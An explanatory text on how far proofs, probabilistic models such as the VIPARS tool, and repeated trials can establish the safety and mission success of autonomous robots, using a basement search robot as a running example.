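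A conditional guarantee is still useful because it helps engineers find the cause of a collision. If the robot hits a fixed obstacle, at least one assumption was false. Perhaps the brakes were weaker than b, the motor was stronger than A, a decision took longer than e, the robot misjudged the distance, or its software differed from the model. The proof rules out a flaw in the stopping rule itself, so engineers can investigate the assumptions one at a time.

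They still need tests to do so. Paulson (2025) concludes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants verification to replace testing. The developers of the verified seL4 kernel still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and its behaviour alongside other software. They also test verified code to confirm that it does what they intended. Paulson warns that software tests can mislead in a way that a test drive usually doesn't, because a faulty program can run well and still fail badly under one very specific condition.

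Much of Fetzer's argument still holds after these replies. A running robot is a physical system, and no proof can make a claim about it certain. The replies do refute the conclusion that verification is useless, but Fetzer denied having held it. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, part of an online discussion, Fetzer (1990) accepted proofs as one method among several for assessing software. Charlie Martin, an opponent in the debate, agreed with nearly everything Fetzer wrote. Fetzer's first premise applies only to people who promise certainty. He also thought that testing matters more when mistakes are more serious, so a radiation therapy machine needs far more of it than a video game.

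Smith's main premises also hold. Models are partial, and a correctness proof does not show whether the model fits. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten researchers who signed the letter against Fetzer, later made the same point in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith's claim that no theory connects models to the world matters less for a single quantity such as braking, because an engineer can measure it without a general theory.

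### What published guarantees assume

Readers need to know a proof's assumptions to judge how useful it is. Li and colleagues examined which assumptions researchers reported in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of these papers, 43 were about verification, 36 were about control, and 25 were about methods that check or correct a system while it runs.

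The researchers marked every passage that stated a guarantee or a condition for one, looking for wording such as "assume" and "provided that". After they discarded untestable conditions, 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees remained. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, which they developed as they read, and grouped the labels into four categories. To check consistency, they labelled a sample of 10 to 20 per cent twice.

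| Category | Possible example for the basement robot | Share of assumption labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The equations of motion describe the real robot accurately | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Nobody walks towards the robot faster than 1 m/s | 19.0% |
| Physical | The brakes achieve at least 2 m/s² | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | The laser detects every obstacle within 8 m | 8.5% |

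Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27 per cent of the guarantee labels. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the conditions for safety guarantees than of those for performance guarantees, even though a robot usually has to detect an obstacle to avoid it. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

One example they give of a precise sensing assumption, from a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, is that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. Suppose the basement robot scans ten times a second and may miss up to two scans in any ten. If it misses two in a row, it waits 0.3 seconds for new information instead of 0.1, which raises the required gap in the stopping formula from 0.41 m to 0.77 m. An engineer can compare this assumption with the robot's logs and adjust the gap if necessary, which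 would not be possible with an unstated assumption of "good sensing".

Many of the systems used neural networks, but the papers rarely stated explicit assumptions about them. The few stated assumptions mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Most papers treated a network like any other smooth function. If a guarantee from one of these papers fails, readers can't easily tell whether the network caused the failure.

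Many safety guarantees also held only for certain starting states. The stopping proof, for example, requires the robot to begin with enough room to stop. It does not apply if a technician switches the robot on while it is rolling towards a wall 10 cm away.

The finding that authors often fail to state their sensing assumptions is stronger evidence about published papers than about engineering practice, because these percentages describe what researchers wrote, which may differ from what real robots depend on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may have led authors to omit assumptions, and that their sample probably contains too few papers on perception and deployed systems. The labelling was also partly subjective, and the broad label for abstraction may include some assumptions about sensors.

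### Specifying what a robot sees

Perception assumptions may be scarce partly because they are hard to write. The braking assumption is a single inequality. A similar assumption for a camera might be that the software reports a person whenever one is within 2 m and in view. But the software receives only numbers. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 brightness values, and a mathematical version of the assumption needs a formula that is true of exactly those sets of values that show a person.

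Nobody knows such a formula. Images of a person standing under a lamp and a person in a dark coat crouching behind a bin may share almost no pixel values, while a life-size poster can produce nearly the same values as a real person. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a car that sees a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and wrongly infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. If engineers could write the formula, they could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

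Engineers usually define an image-recognition task by example. People label thousands of images, and engineers measure how often the network agrees with the labels. The resulting error rate applies to those images, which may not represent the places where the robot will work. The workshop report mentions that training data may underrepresent people carrying umbrellas, and that new kinds of road furniture may not have existed when the data was collected. An error rate can also hide the difference between harmless and dangerous mistakes. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign stops unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph speed limit may drive straight into traffic.

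Another approach is to specify the scene instead of the image. An engineer can describe a three-dimensional room with a person at a known position, compute the image that a camera would record, and require the network to report that position. This avoids defining a person in pixels, but it assumes that the computed image matches what the real camera would record, so any errors in the simulator carry over to the guarantee.

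Engineers can also specify relationships between a network's outputs. For example, they might require that a person detected in one frame also be detected in the next unless something blocks the view. Software can check much of this rule without a definition of a person. However, a network that never detects anyone also satisfies it, so the rule can supplement measured error rates but not replace them.

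### Known and unknown assumptions

Engineers can test some assumptions before the mission. They can measure braking by driving the robot at 1 m/s, applying the brakes and recording how far it travels before it stops. A stopping distance of 0.25 m corresponds to a deceleration of 2 m/s², and a distance of 1 m corresponds to 0.5 m/s². If the weakest of 20 stops gives 1.8 m/s², they might use 1.5 m/s² in the proof to leave a margin, which increases the required gap to 0.51 m. The measurements apply to the floor they tested, in its condition that day.

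Other assumptions depend on what happens later, such as whether the floor is still dry when the robot arrives. The robot can check this during the mission by comparing the braking it commands with the rate at which it slows down. If it brakes briefly at the start of an empty hallway and finds the floor wet, it can reduce its speed for the rest of the journey. If it doesn't brake until a person is in front of it, it will detect the wet floor too late.

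The hardest assumptions to check are those that nobody has thought of. Nobody at Thule had considered the moon, so nobody had measured its radar reflection or programmed the system to recognise it. Proof helps somewhat, because it can't succeed without every condition that its steps require. An engineer who forgot to set a minimum braking rate would be unable to complete the stopping proof. But this exposes only missing conditions on quantities that the model contains. If a radar model treats every echo as coming from a missile or an aircraft, a proof can succeed without any mention of the moon.

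A proof can cover an unforeseen cause if it affects a quantity that the engineer has bounded. Water, oil, dust and worn tyres all weaken braking. A proof with b = 0.5 covers them all, along with any cause that nobody listed, as long as braking stays at or above 0.5 m/s². It does not cover a rotten floorboard that collapses under the robot, because the model does not include the floor's strength.

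### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some AI researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to systems far more complex than the basement robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The central claim is that a good enough world model would make strong guarantees possible even for very capable AI.

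The world model can be uncertain. Suppose it gives the basement floor a 90 per cent chance of being dry, with braking of 2 m/s², and a 10 per cent chance of being wet, with braking of 0.5 m/s². A controller that keeps the 0.41 m gap is safe if the floor is dry, so the verifier can show that the probability of a collision is at most 10 per cent. If the specification allows only one collision in a thousand missions, the verifier must reject this controller. It could accept one that keeps a gap of 1.32 m, which is safe whether the floor is dry or wet.

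Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can at best provide guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world, over short periods. This is close to Smith's argument, but the modeling problem is much larger, because a model that could rule out harm from a powerful AI might need to include human bodies and whole societies, rather than the floors and walls that a robot's model needs. Even an accurate model would need detailed measurements of the world's current state.

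Supporters of the approach can reply that a world model only has to be accurate, or err on the side of caution, about things that affect the safety specification. The stopping proof, for example, doesn't depend on the colour of the walls. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler controller when they disagree. These replies are convincing for errors that are gradual or that engineers can bound in advance, but weaker when the model omits something that causes harm before a monitor can react.

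In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. By 2026 AI could write long proofs, which should make verification much easier, but the world model remained difficult. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still describes building environment models that are both realistic and simple enough for formal reasoning as a major obstacle. Its roadmap places certified autonomous systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning more than 20 years away.

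### Bounded and open environments

According to the same workshop report, the clearest successes so far are in tightly constrained settings, such as closed factories and warehouses. There, engineers can limit the surroundings, the robot's tasks and its contact with people closely enough to support rigorous assurance. A warehouse owner can make the building match the model by keeping the floor dry, the lighting constant and the public out.

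*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* treats such restrictions as sensible engineering choices in many cases. One example is a maintenance robot for solar farms, which works inside a fence and has little contact with people. A fire-fighting drone is much further from unrestricted use, partly because engineers have not resolved the uncertainty in its perception. Household robots have to deal with adults, children and pets in homes their designers have never seen. The report finds that the field is still far from supporting equally strong claims in open environments like these. It also warns that engineers can restrict a robot so heavily that it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

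The basement search is small but hard to bound, because the operator can't dry the floor, repair the lights or clear the hallway before the robot enters, and the people who hid the weapon may have deliberately blocked the way.

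## Predicting the probability of success from a model

An analyst who can estimate how often each condition occurs can calculate how often the robot would succeed. With a worst-case proof, by contrast, the robot has to drive on every floor as though it were wet, even if only one floor in ten is.

The result is a guarantee such as "the robot has at least an 80 per cent chance of reaching the goal before time T". Lyons, Arkin and their colleagues use 80 per cent in most of their examples, but an operator could choose any threshold.

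Safety criteria of this kind need to specify whether a probability applies at each moment or to the mission as a whole. Two robots could have at least an 80 per cent chance of being a metre apart at every moment and still be unlikely to stay a metre apart throughout. If ten moments mattered and the robots had an independent 80 per cent chance at each, they would keep their distance for the whole mission only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Lyons and Arkin's formula for keeping two robots apart has the weaker, moment-by-moment form.

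### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a robot is to reach a given state, whereas ordinary model checking shows only whether it can. The simplest model for this is a Markov chain, a set of states in which every transition has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state.

Suppose the basement robot can be in the hallway, in the doorway, inside the room, or stuck, and that each step takes 10 seconds. From the hallway, it reaches the doorway with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put. From the doorway, it enters the room with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.1, and gets permanently stuck with probability 0.1.

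Let h(n) be the chance of entering the room within n steps from the hallway, and d(n) the same chance from the doorway. Both are zero when n is zero. After that,

d(n) = 0.8 + 0.1 × d(n − 1)

h(n) = 0.7 × d(n − 1) + 0.3 × h(n − 1)

| Time limit | Chance from the doorway | Chance from the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.800 | 0 |
| 20 s | 0.880 | 0.560 |
| 30 s | 0.888 | 0.784 |
| 40 s | 0.889 | 0.857 |
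| No limit | 0.889 | 0.889 |

A robot that starts in the hallway therefore meets an 80 per cent criterion with a 40-second limit but not with a 30-second one. It can't meet a 90 per cent criterion with any time limit, because one robot in nine eventually gets stuck.

A Markov decision process adds choices to the chain. Suppose the robot can also go through the doorway slowly, in which case it enters the room with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays in the doorway without getting stuck. A checker can work backwards from the deadline and pick the better option at each step. The best plan is to go slowly unless only one step remains. This raises the chance of success within 30 seconds from 0.784 to 0.812, so the robot meets the criterion 10 seconds earlier.

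*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, reports a clear trend towards this second use, in which engineers generate a controller together with a probabilistic guarantee instead of checking a finished controller. Some robots repeat the calculation during a mission as their map changes. This helps the robot choose its next action, but an operator deciding whether to send the robot still needs a prediction before the mission.

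The method has the same difficulty with size as ordinary model checking. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a farm robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light. The researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the chance that the robot injures someone as it moves between rows. Every variable in a PRISM model needs a limited range of values, and the automatically generated model was larger than the researchers expected. The basement robot's model had 1.7 million states even without sensor errors or uncertain obstacles.

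### How VIPARS works

Lyons, Arkin and their colleagues built a tool called VIPARS (Verification in PARS) to predict a mission's chance of success without listing states. In MissionLab, a graphical design tool, the operator draws the mission program as a chart of behaviours and triggers. For example, one behaviour drives the robot to a chosen point, and a trigger ends it when the robot arrives. The operator also selects models of the robot, its sensors and the building, and sets the performance criterion. The researchers planned a standard library of such models but built only the ones needed for their experiments.

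The next step is to translate the chart into PARS, a process algebra. A process algebra is a notation for programs that run at the same time and exchange messages, with rules for rewriting one combination of programs as another. *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions* (O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues) describes software that does the translation, although the researchers did it by hand for the waypoint and biohazard experiments below.

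In PARS, the robot's body and its surroundings are processes too. For a trip to a single point, the controller process reads the robot's position, checks whether the goal is still too far away, sends a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and repeats. The robot process waits for one time step, moves at the speed it received plus a random error, reports its new position with another random error, and repeats.

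VIPARS merges these two loops into one. It then extracts a flow function, an equation that gives the value of a variable after one pass through the loop from the values before it. For the robot's position, the flow function is

new position = position + time step × (k × (goal − position − odometer error) + motor error)

The constant k sets how fast the robot drives at a given distance from the goal, and the odometer estimates its position from wheel turns. Given specific values for the two errors, the equation gives one step of one possible run. To cover all possible runs, VIPARS treats the position as a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread.

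The last stage uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables at one time step determine which variables at the next. At each step, VIPARS updates the distributions and calculates the probability that the robot has met the criterion by then. It stops when this probability passes the operator's threshold or the time runs out. The output includes a curve of the probability of success against time.

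Suppose the robot drives down the 24 m hallway at 0.5 m/s, and each one-second step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After 48 steps the mean position is 24 m. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to 48 × 4 = 192 cm², so the standard deviation is about 14 cm. The robot then has a 93 per cent chance of being within 25 cm of the goal.

This calculation depends heavily on the errors at each step being independent. If a soft tyre produced the same error at every step of a run, the errors would not partly cancel, the standard deviation would be 96 cm, and the chance of success would fall to 21 per cent. Measurements over a single short distance could not distinguish repeated errors from independent ones. In *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues calibrated their robot by driving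 it over several distances, turning it through several angles, and fitting the errors to the distance or angle moved.

If a robot drives close to a corner, some runs get past and others end against the wall. A single bell curve for the robot's position would be centred between the two groups, where the robot may never be. Lyons and colleagues therefore use a mixture of several bell curves, each with a weight. When part of a curve overlaps a wall, VIPARS splits it into a piece that stops and a piece that continues. The chance of success is the total weight of the pieces that reach the goal.

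In *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues extend the method to obstacles that may or may not be present. They found that their earlier mixtures did not record which possible robot positions had led to which sensor readings, so the tool could apply a swerve to runs in which the robot had seen nothing to avoid. They fixed this by giving each curve a colour label and combining only curves whose labels match.

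### What VIPARS gives up

A bell curve on a flat floor of any size needs five numbers, two for its centre and three for its shape. A mixture of ten curves needs 60, including the weights, while the hallway grid has 4,800 squares. Merging the loops also avoids checking every order in which the separate processes might act. As a result, many predictions take at most a few minutes.

VIPARS accepts only programs in which every process is a loop that repeats the same body and the messages between the loops fit a repeating pattern. Lyons and Arkin's group argue that this suits behaviour-based robots, which respond to what they sense through a set of simple behaviours. They acknowledge that other robot programs may be harder to convert.

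The analysis is also less exhaustive than model checking. When several robots act at once, VIPARS follows only the most likely order in which their behaviours finish. The number of curves in a mixture grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Lyons and colleagues keep at most ten and discard those with the lowest weights. The discarded curves represent the least likely outcomes, which could include a rare but catastrophic failure. This is a serious weakness for high-consequence missions, and it may partly explain a prediction of 100 per cent success.

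### The waypoint mission

The researchers tested VIPARS on the route into their own basement. A four-wheeled Pioneer 3-AT had to climb the ramp, follow a hallway about 40 m long, turn a corner and enter the target room. It estimated its position from its own movements and had no active obstacle avoidance. VIPARS gave a probability for each of the five waypoints, and the researchers multiplied them:

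0.91 × 0.99 × 0.81 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.715

The real robot succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, or 70 per cent. In most of the failures, it got stuck at the corner near the third waypoint, which also had the lowest predicted probability of success.

To compare the two figures, the researchers tested whether the true success rate was lower than the prediction, which they rounded to 72 per cent. The difference was only 0.28 standard errors, so they didn't reject the prediction. But this doesn't show that 72 per cent is accurate. With 28 successes in 40 runs, the same test at the 5 per cent level would have passed any prediction up to about 80 per cent. It would even have passed a prediction of 10 per cent, because it could reject only predictions that were too high. Those are the most worrying errors, since overconfidence could send a robot on a mission it is likely to fail.

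The 40 runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 82 per cent for the true success rate. The prediction lies near the middle of this range, but the match is so close partly by luck. Even if the true rate were exactly 71.5 per cent, the success rate observed in 40 runs would typically differ from it by 5 or 6 percentage points.

### Whether the model was right for the right reason

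The waypoint model had no walls. In the model, the robot failed if it didn't get close enough to a waypoint in time, while the real robot usually failed by jamming against a corner. The totals could therefore have matched by coincidence.

The predicted position error shows how this might happen. At the third waypoint, the sideways error had a standard deviation of about 22 cm. If sideways error alone decided success, a probability of 0.81 would correspond to a tolerance of about 29 cm on either side. A tolerance of 20 cm would lower the probability to 0.64 for that leg and about 56 per cent for the whole mission, while 40 cm would raise them to 0.93 and 82 per cent. So the prediction can match reality for the right reason only if the tolerance around the waypoint is close to the real clearance at the corner.

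Although the model left out the wall, it probably still captured the main cause, which was sideways drift. The third leg was by far the longest of the last four, at about 42 m, and the predicted sideways error more than doubled along it. A robot with no obstacle avoidance that drifts sideways down a long hallway is likely to reach the corner out of line and hit it.

The individual probabilities also imply where failures should occur:

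| Waypoint | Predicted chance | Expected failures in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.3 |

The model predicts about 11 failures, 7 of them at the third waypoint. The robot had 12, most of them at that waypoint. Comparing the counts at every waypoint would be a stronger test than comparing the totals, because a model with the wrong mechanism would be less likely to pass it.

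A separate experiment by Lyons and colleagues did include a wall. They drove the robot in a straight line, without using its sensors, past a box representing a corner, and counted a collision as a failure. VIPARS predicted that the robot would not meet an 80 per cent criterion. In 40 trials, the measured success rate differed from the prediction by 0.31 standard errors, or at most about 2.5 percentage points. This supports the way the tool handles walls, although 40 trials again leave a wide margin of error.

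The breakdown by waypoint is useful even if the total is somewhat wrong. Before launch, an operator could see that the long hallway was the main problem, since the mission would have only an 81 per cent chance of success even if the other four legs were certain to succeed. The obvious improvement would be to add a waypoint or a position check before the corner.

### The biohazard search

In another test, the robot had to search a room of about 10 by 12 m for a red bucket. It wandered at random until its camera detected the bucket, then drove towards it. It had 60 seconds to complete the task. The researchers spread the bucket's position evenly across the room over 106 trials, and the robot succeeded in 88 of them, or 83 per cent. VIPARS had predicted a success rate of 85 per cent.

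This model did include the room's walls, the laser scanner and the camera. The larger number of trials also makes the comparison more informative, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 75 to 89 per cent. The researchers used the same one-sided test and concluded that the prediction was valid. However, failing to reject a prediction doesn't show that it is valid, and the test would have passed any prediction up to about 88 per cent. The waypoint, corner and search predictions all came within 3 percentage points of the results, which is still encouraging because a poor model would be unlikely to do that three times.

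The test gives little evidence of how the robot would perform in a cluttered room. The middle of the room was empty, well lit and tiled, and the program recognised the bucket by its colour. A real search might involve a grey canister behind a shelf. The 85 per cent is also an average over bucket positions, so the robot's chance of success may have been much lower for a bucket in a far corner than for one near the door.

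### Two robots and uncertain obstacles

Lyons and colleagues next tested a mission based on bounding overwatch, an infantry tactic in which one unit advances while another keeps watch. One robot drove to a lookout point and sent a "Cleared" message, and the other then drove to the next point. They alternated until one reached the biohazard. One to three rubbish bins stood inside marked areas along the route. The model included these areas but not the bins' positions within them.

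The mission succeeded if both robots finished within a given distance of their goals and within a given time. The researchers compared the predictions with 100 real runs only after completing both, so neither set of results influenced the other.

The researchers divided the possible criteria into likely failure, where VIPARS predicted a zero chance of success, likely success, where it predicted 100 per cent, and an uncertain band between them. VIPARS predicted failure if both robots had to finish within 0.5 m of their goals, and success if they had to finish within 2 m. Most of the disagreement between its predictions and the real runs fell in the uncertain band, and the researchers advise operators not to set their criteria there. An operator can avoid the band by changing the robots, their sensors or their speed limits, or by accepting a less precise finish.

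At the edge of the likely-success region, VIPARS predicted a probability of 1.0 and the measured success rate was about 0.99. Taken literally, a probability of 1.0 rules out failure, so a single failure refutes it. The researchers reasonably treat this difference as small, but when failures are rare and serious, it may determine whether operators send the robot. One failure in 100 runs is also consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 5 per cent.

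The model assumed that every message arrived immediately and without errors. If a "Cleared" message were lost in a real building, the second robot might wait indefinitely. The researchers say they could add radio limitations to the model, but the 100 runs don't test how accurate the prediction would then be.

### Localisation and the problem of time

Many robots correct their position estimates by comparing laser readings with a map, a process called localisation. Two research groups tested two missions in which a robot with localisation software followed a series of waypoints, running each mission 50 times on the real robot. One group made the predictions and the other ran the robot, and they shared results only at the end.

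The researchers modelled the localisation software in two ways. The simpler model blends the odometer's estimate with the true position. The odometer's share starts at 100 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its current value at each step, which leaves it at about 37 per cent after 100 steps. The estimate always improves in this model, so the modelled robot cannot get lost, for example by confusing two similar corridors. The other model runs the software itself on simulated sensor data during the prediction. It was slower but agreed better with the real runs.

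Predictions of the robot's final position were good, but predictions of its finishing time were much worse. With a time limit of 415 seconds, VIPARS predicted an 18 per cent chance of success for one mission, but the real robot succeeded in 76 per cent of its runs. An operator who trusted the prediction would probably have cancelled the mission. The one-sided test from the earlier experiments would have passed this prediction, because the robot did better than predicted.

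Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing A-Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions that include Localization Software*, trace the problem to how VIPARS represents time. Position is a random variable with its own flow function, but time is only a count of steps through the network. They suggest giving time its own distribution. The 415-second limit also fell in the uncertain band, where the curve of success against time rises steeply and a small error in timing causes a large error in probability. The miss is therefore less damaging than one of the same size on a flat part of the curve, but it is still a problem for missions with a fixed deadline, such as finding a weapon before midnight.

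The predictions also helped the researchers judge whether the robot needed localisation. VIPARS predicted that one mission would always end in a collision without it, but predicted success after they moved the last waypoints by 15 cm. They did not run either version on the real robot. If the prediction is correct, a small change to the route could replace complicated software, but because 15 cm changes the result so completely, the prediction also depends on an accurate map.

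### Starting from a range of positions

VIPARS needs a specified distribution for the robot's starting position. In *Establishing Performance Guarantees for Behavior-Based Robot Missions Using an SMT Solver*, Tang, Lyons and Arkin replaced the Bayesian network with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver can accept a range of starting positions.

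For a trip of 1 m from a known starting point, the network predicted nearly the same path as the solver, in 1.5 seconds rather than 10. The researchers then let the average starting position be anywhere in a square 50 cm wide. After 180 seconds, the solver found a starting position near one edge of the square from which the robot had at least an 80 per cent chance of reaching the goal.

This answer helps someone choose where to place the robot. It doesn't guarantee success from everywhere in the square, because the solver looked for only one position that works. To cover the whole square, an engineer would have the solver search for a position that fails the criterion. If the solver showed that none exists, every position in the square would meet the criterion.

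Such a proof could be slow. In a timing test by Tang and colleagues, proving that no solution existed took 7 seconds for 7 steps and 1,934 seconds for 11 steps. The test involved one robot driving to one waypoint, so the method is far from handling the full basement mission.

### Unfamiliar buildings and floors

The VIPARS experiments used Pioneer robots that the researchers had calibrated on indoor floors. A different robot, or the same robot on carpet or wet concrete, would need new measurements. The predictions also don't allow for calibration error. If the sideways drift in the hallway were 10 per cent larger than the researchers measured, the tolerance calculation above would give the waypoint mission about a 68 per cent chance instead of 71.5.

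To predict the robot's chances in the leaking basement, an analyst would need to know how the robot moves on a wet floor and how likely the floor is to be wet. Engineers can measure its movement on another wet floor. The probability of a leak is harder to find, and an invented figure would make the prediction look more precise than it is. The obstacles in the overwatch mission were also uncertain, but the researchers knew in advance where they might be and what size they were.

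Other researchers have tried to guarantee performance without specifying the positions of obstacles in advance. Princeton Engineering's *A small drone flies down a corridor while avoiding obstacles* (2020) describes an experiment by Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar with a small drone in an 18 m corridor containing cardboard cylinders. The guaranteed success rate was 88.4 per cent, and the drone avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 trials. That result agrees with the guarantee, but it is also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72 per cent.

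Their method infers a bound for new environments from the robot's performance in a sample of training environments. Nobody has to model the particular corridor, but the new layouts must come from the same distribution as the training ones. If someone has deliberately blocked the way to a weapon, there may be no reason to expect the building's layout to come from that distribution.

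## What repeated trials can show

An engineer who can run the real robot many times doesn't need a model of its wheels or the floor, because the results already include the effects of both. The number of trials required depends on the claim the engineer wants to make.

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability R on each trial, and no trial affects another. Its chance of succeeding n times in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least R with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer needs a test that a robot at exactly R would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

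Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For R = 0.9 the formula gives 28.4, so the engineer needs 29 trials. Other claims need these numbers:

| Claimed success rate | No failures, 50% confidence | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |

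Cutting the claimed failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about half as many again. If each basement rehearsal takes ten minutes, showing 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence takes 50 hours of rehearsals without a failure, and showing 99.9 per cent reliability takes 500.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to driverless cars. It notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components. This standard requires less than a quarter of the trials, but it gives a component that falls just short of the claim an even chance of passing.

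### Failures and repairs

An engineer who allows for one failure needs over 50% more trials to support the same minimum success rate. If the number of trials is fixed, a failure lowers that minimum. The vendor's 20 flawless rehearsals in the basement supported a success rate of at least 0.86, but with one failure among them they would have supported only 0.78.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why it is unsafe to repair a fault and leave the failure out of the count. The repair may not work or may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse the new fault could be. The earlier successes also came from a different program. A cautious vendor who repairs the software after the 28th trial therefore has 29 more to run.

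What trials can show also depends on whether the log records the kind of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a component that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In its example, the component makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. These results support a rate of missed dangers below about 1.3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor who cautiously counted all four as missed dangers would get a bound of 1.8 in 10,000. Using a Bayesian method, which updates an assessor's initial beliefs with the results, Salako and Muhammad show that seemingly cautious uses of such logs can still produce overconfident claims.

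### Stopping when the results look good

The trial-count formula assumes that the engineer decided in advance when to stop. Suppose the vendor wants to claim 90 per cent and will stop as soon as the results support the claim. If the first 29 trials include a failure, the vendor continues to 46 trials, where one failure is acceptable, and then, if necessary, to 61 with two, 76 with three and 89 with four.

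Each of these tests would be valid on its own. But a robot whose true success rate is exactly 90 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing the first and an 11.5 per cent chance of passing at least one of the five. The vendor would still report 95 per cent confidence. With no limit on the number of checks, the robot would be certain to pass eventually.

The vendor could schedule the checks in advance and divide the 5 per cent risk of error among them. Another method allows a check after every trial and remains valid whenever the vendor stops. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) explains this method as a series of bets.

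Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the robot will succeed. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.08, and each failure multiplies it by 0.28. If the robot's success rate is exactly 90 per cent, the bet is fair, because

0.9 × 1.08 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 1.

If the robot succeeds less than 90 per cent of the time, the gambler loses money on average. Suppose many gamblers each start with £1 and bet on robots that succeed at most 90 per cent of the time. At most one gambler in 20 can ever reach £20. If more did, and they stopped there, the average gambler would finish with more than £1, which is impossible when the bets are fair or worse. Mathematicians call this limit Ville's inequality. So when the gambler's money reaches £20, the vendor can claim a success rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many trials it took.

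Being able to stop at any time requires extra trials. At these stakes, the gambler needs 39 straight successes to reach £20, compared with 29 in the fixed plan. If one trial fails, the gambler needs 57 trials in total, compared with 46. A gambler who staked everything on each trial would reach £20 after 29 straight successes, but one failure would leave nothing to bet with.

Chen and Weng illustrate the danger of ordinary bounds with eight simulated attempts at a task whose true success rate is 55 per cent. Only one succeeded, and as the results came in, some ordinary methods gave ranges that excluded the true rate. Their own method uses simulators to choose the stakes, which can tighten the bound without making it invalid.

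### One failure per billion hours

Some safety requirements are far beyond the last row of the table. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Two papers from 1993 argue that nobody can show by testing that complex software meets such a requirement. One is Littlewood and Strigini's, and the other is Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their shared argument depends on these premises:

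1. The requirement is a number, so the evidence has to support that number.
2. Software fails when an input exposes a design fault. Such inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures occur as if at random, at a constant rate.
3. Testers observe only whether the system fails.
4. A test takes about as long as the operation it represents.
5. No other evidence can make up the difference.

If failures occur at a rate λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). At one failure per billion hours, this chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running day and night, it would take about 340 years.

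Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. They calculate that if an observer knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the system must therefore first be observed running for a billion hours without failing.

Most of both papers is about possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli try this on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

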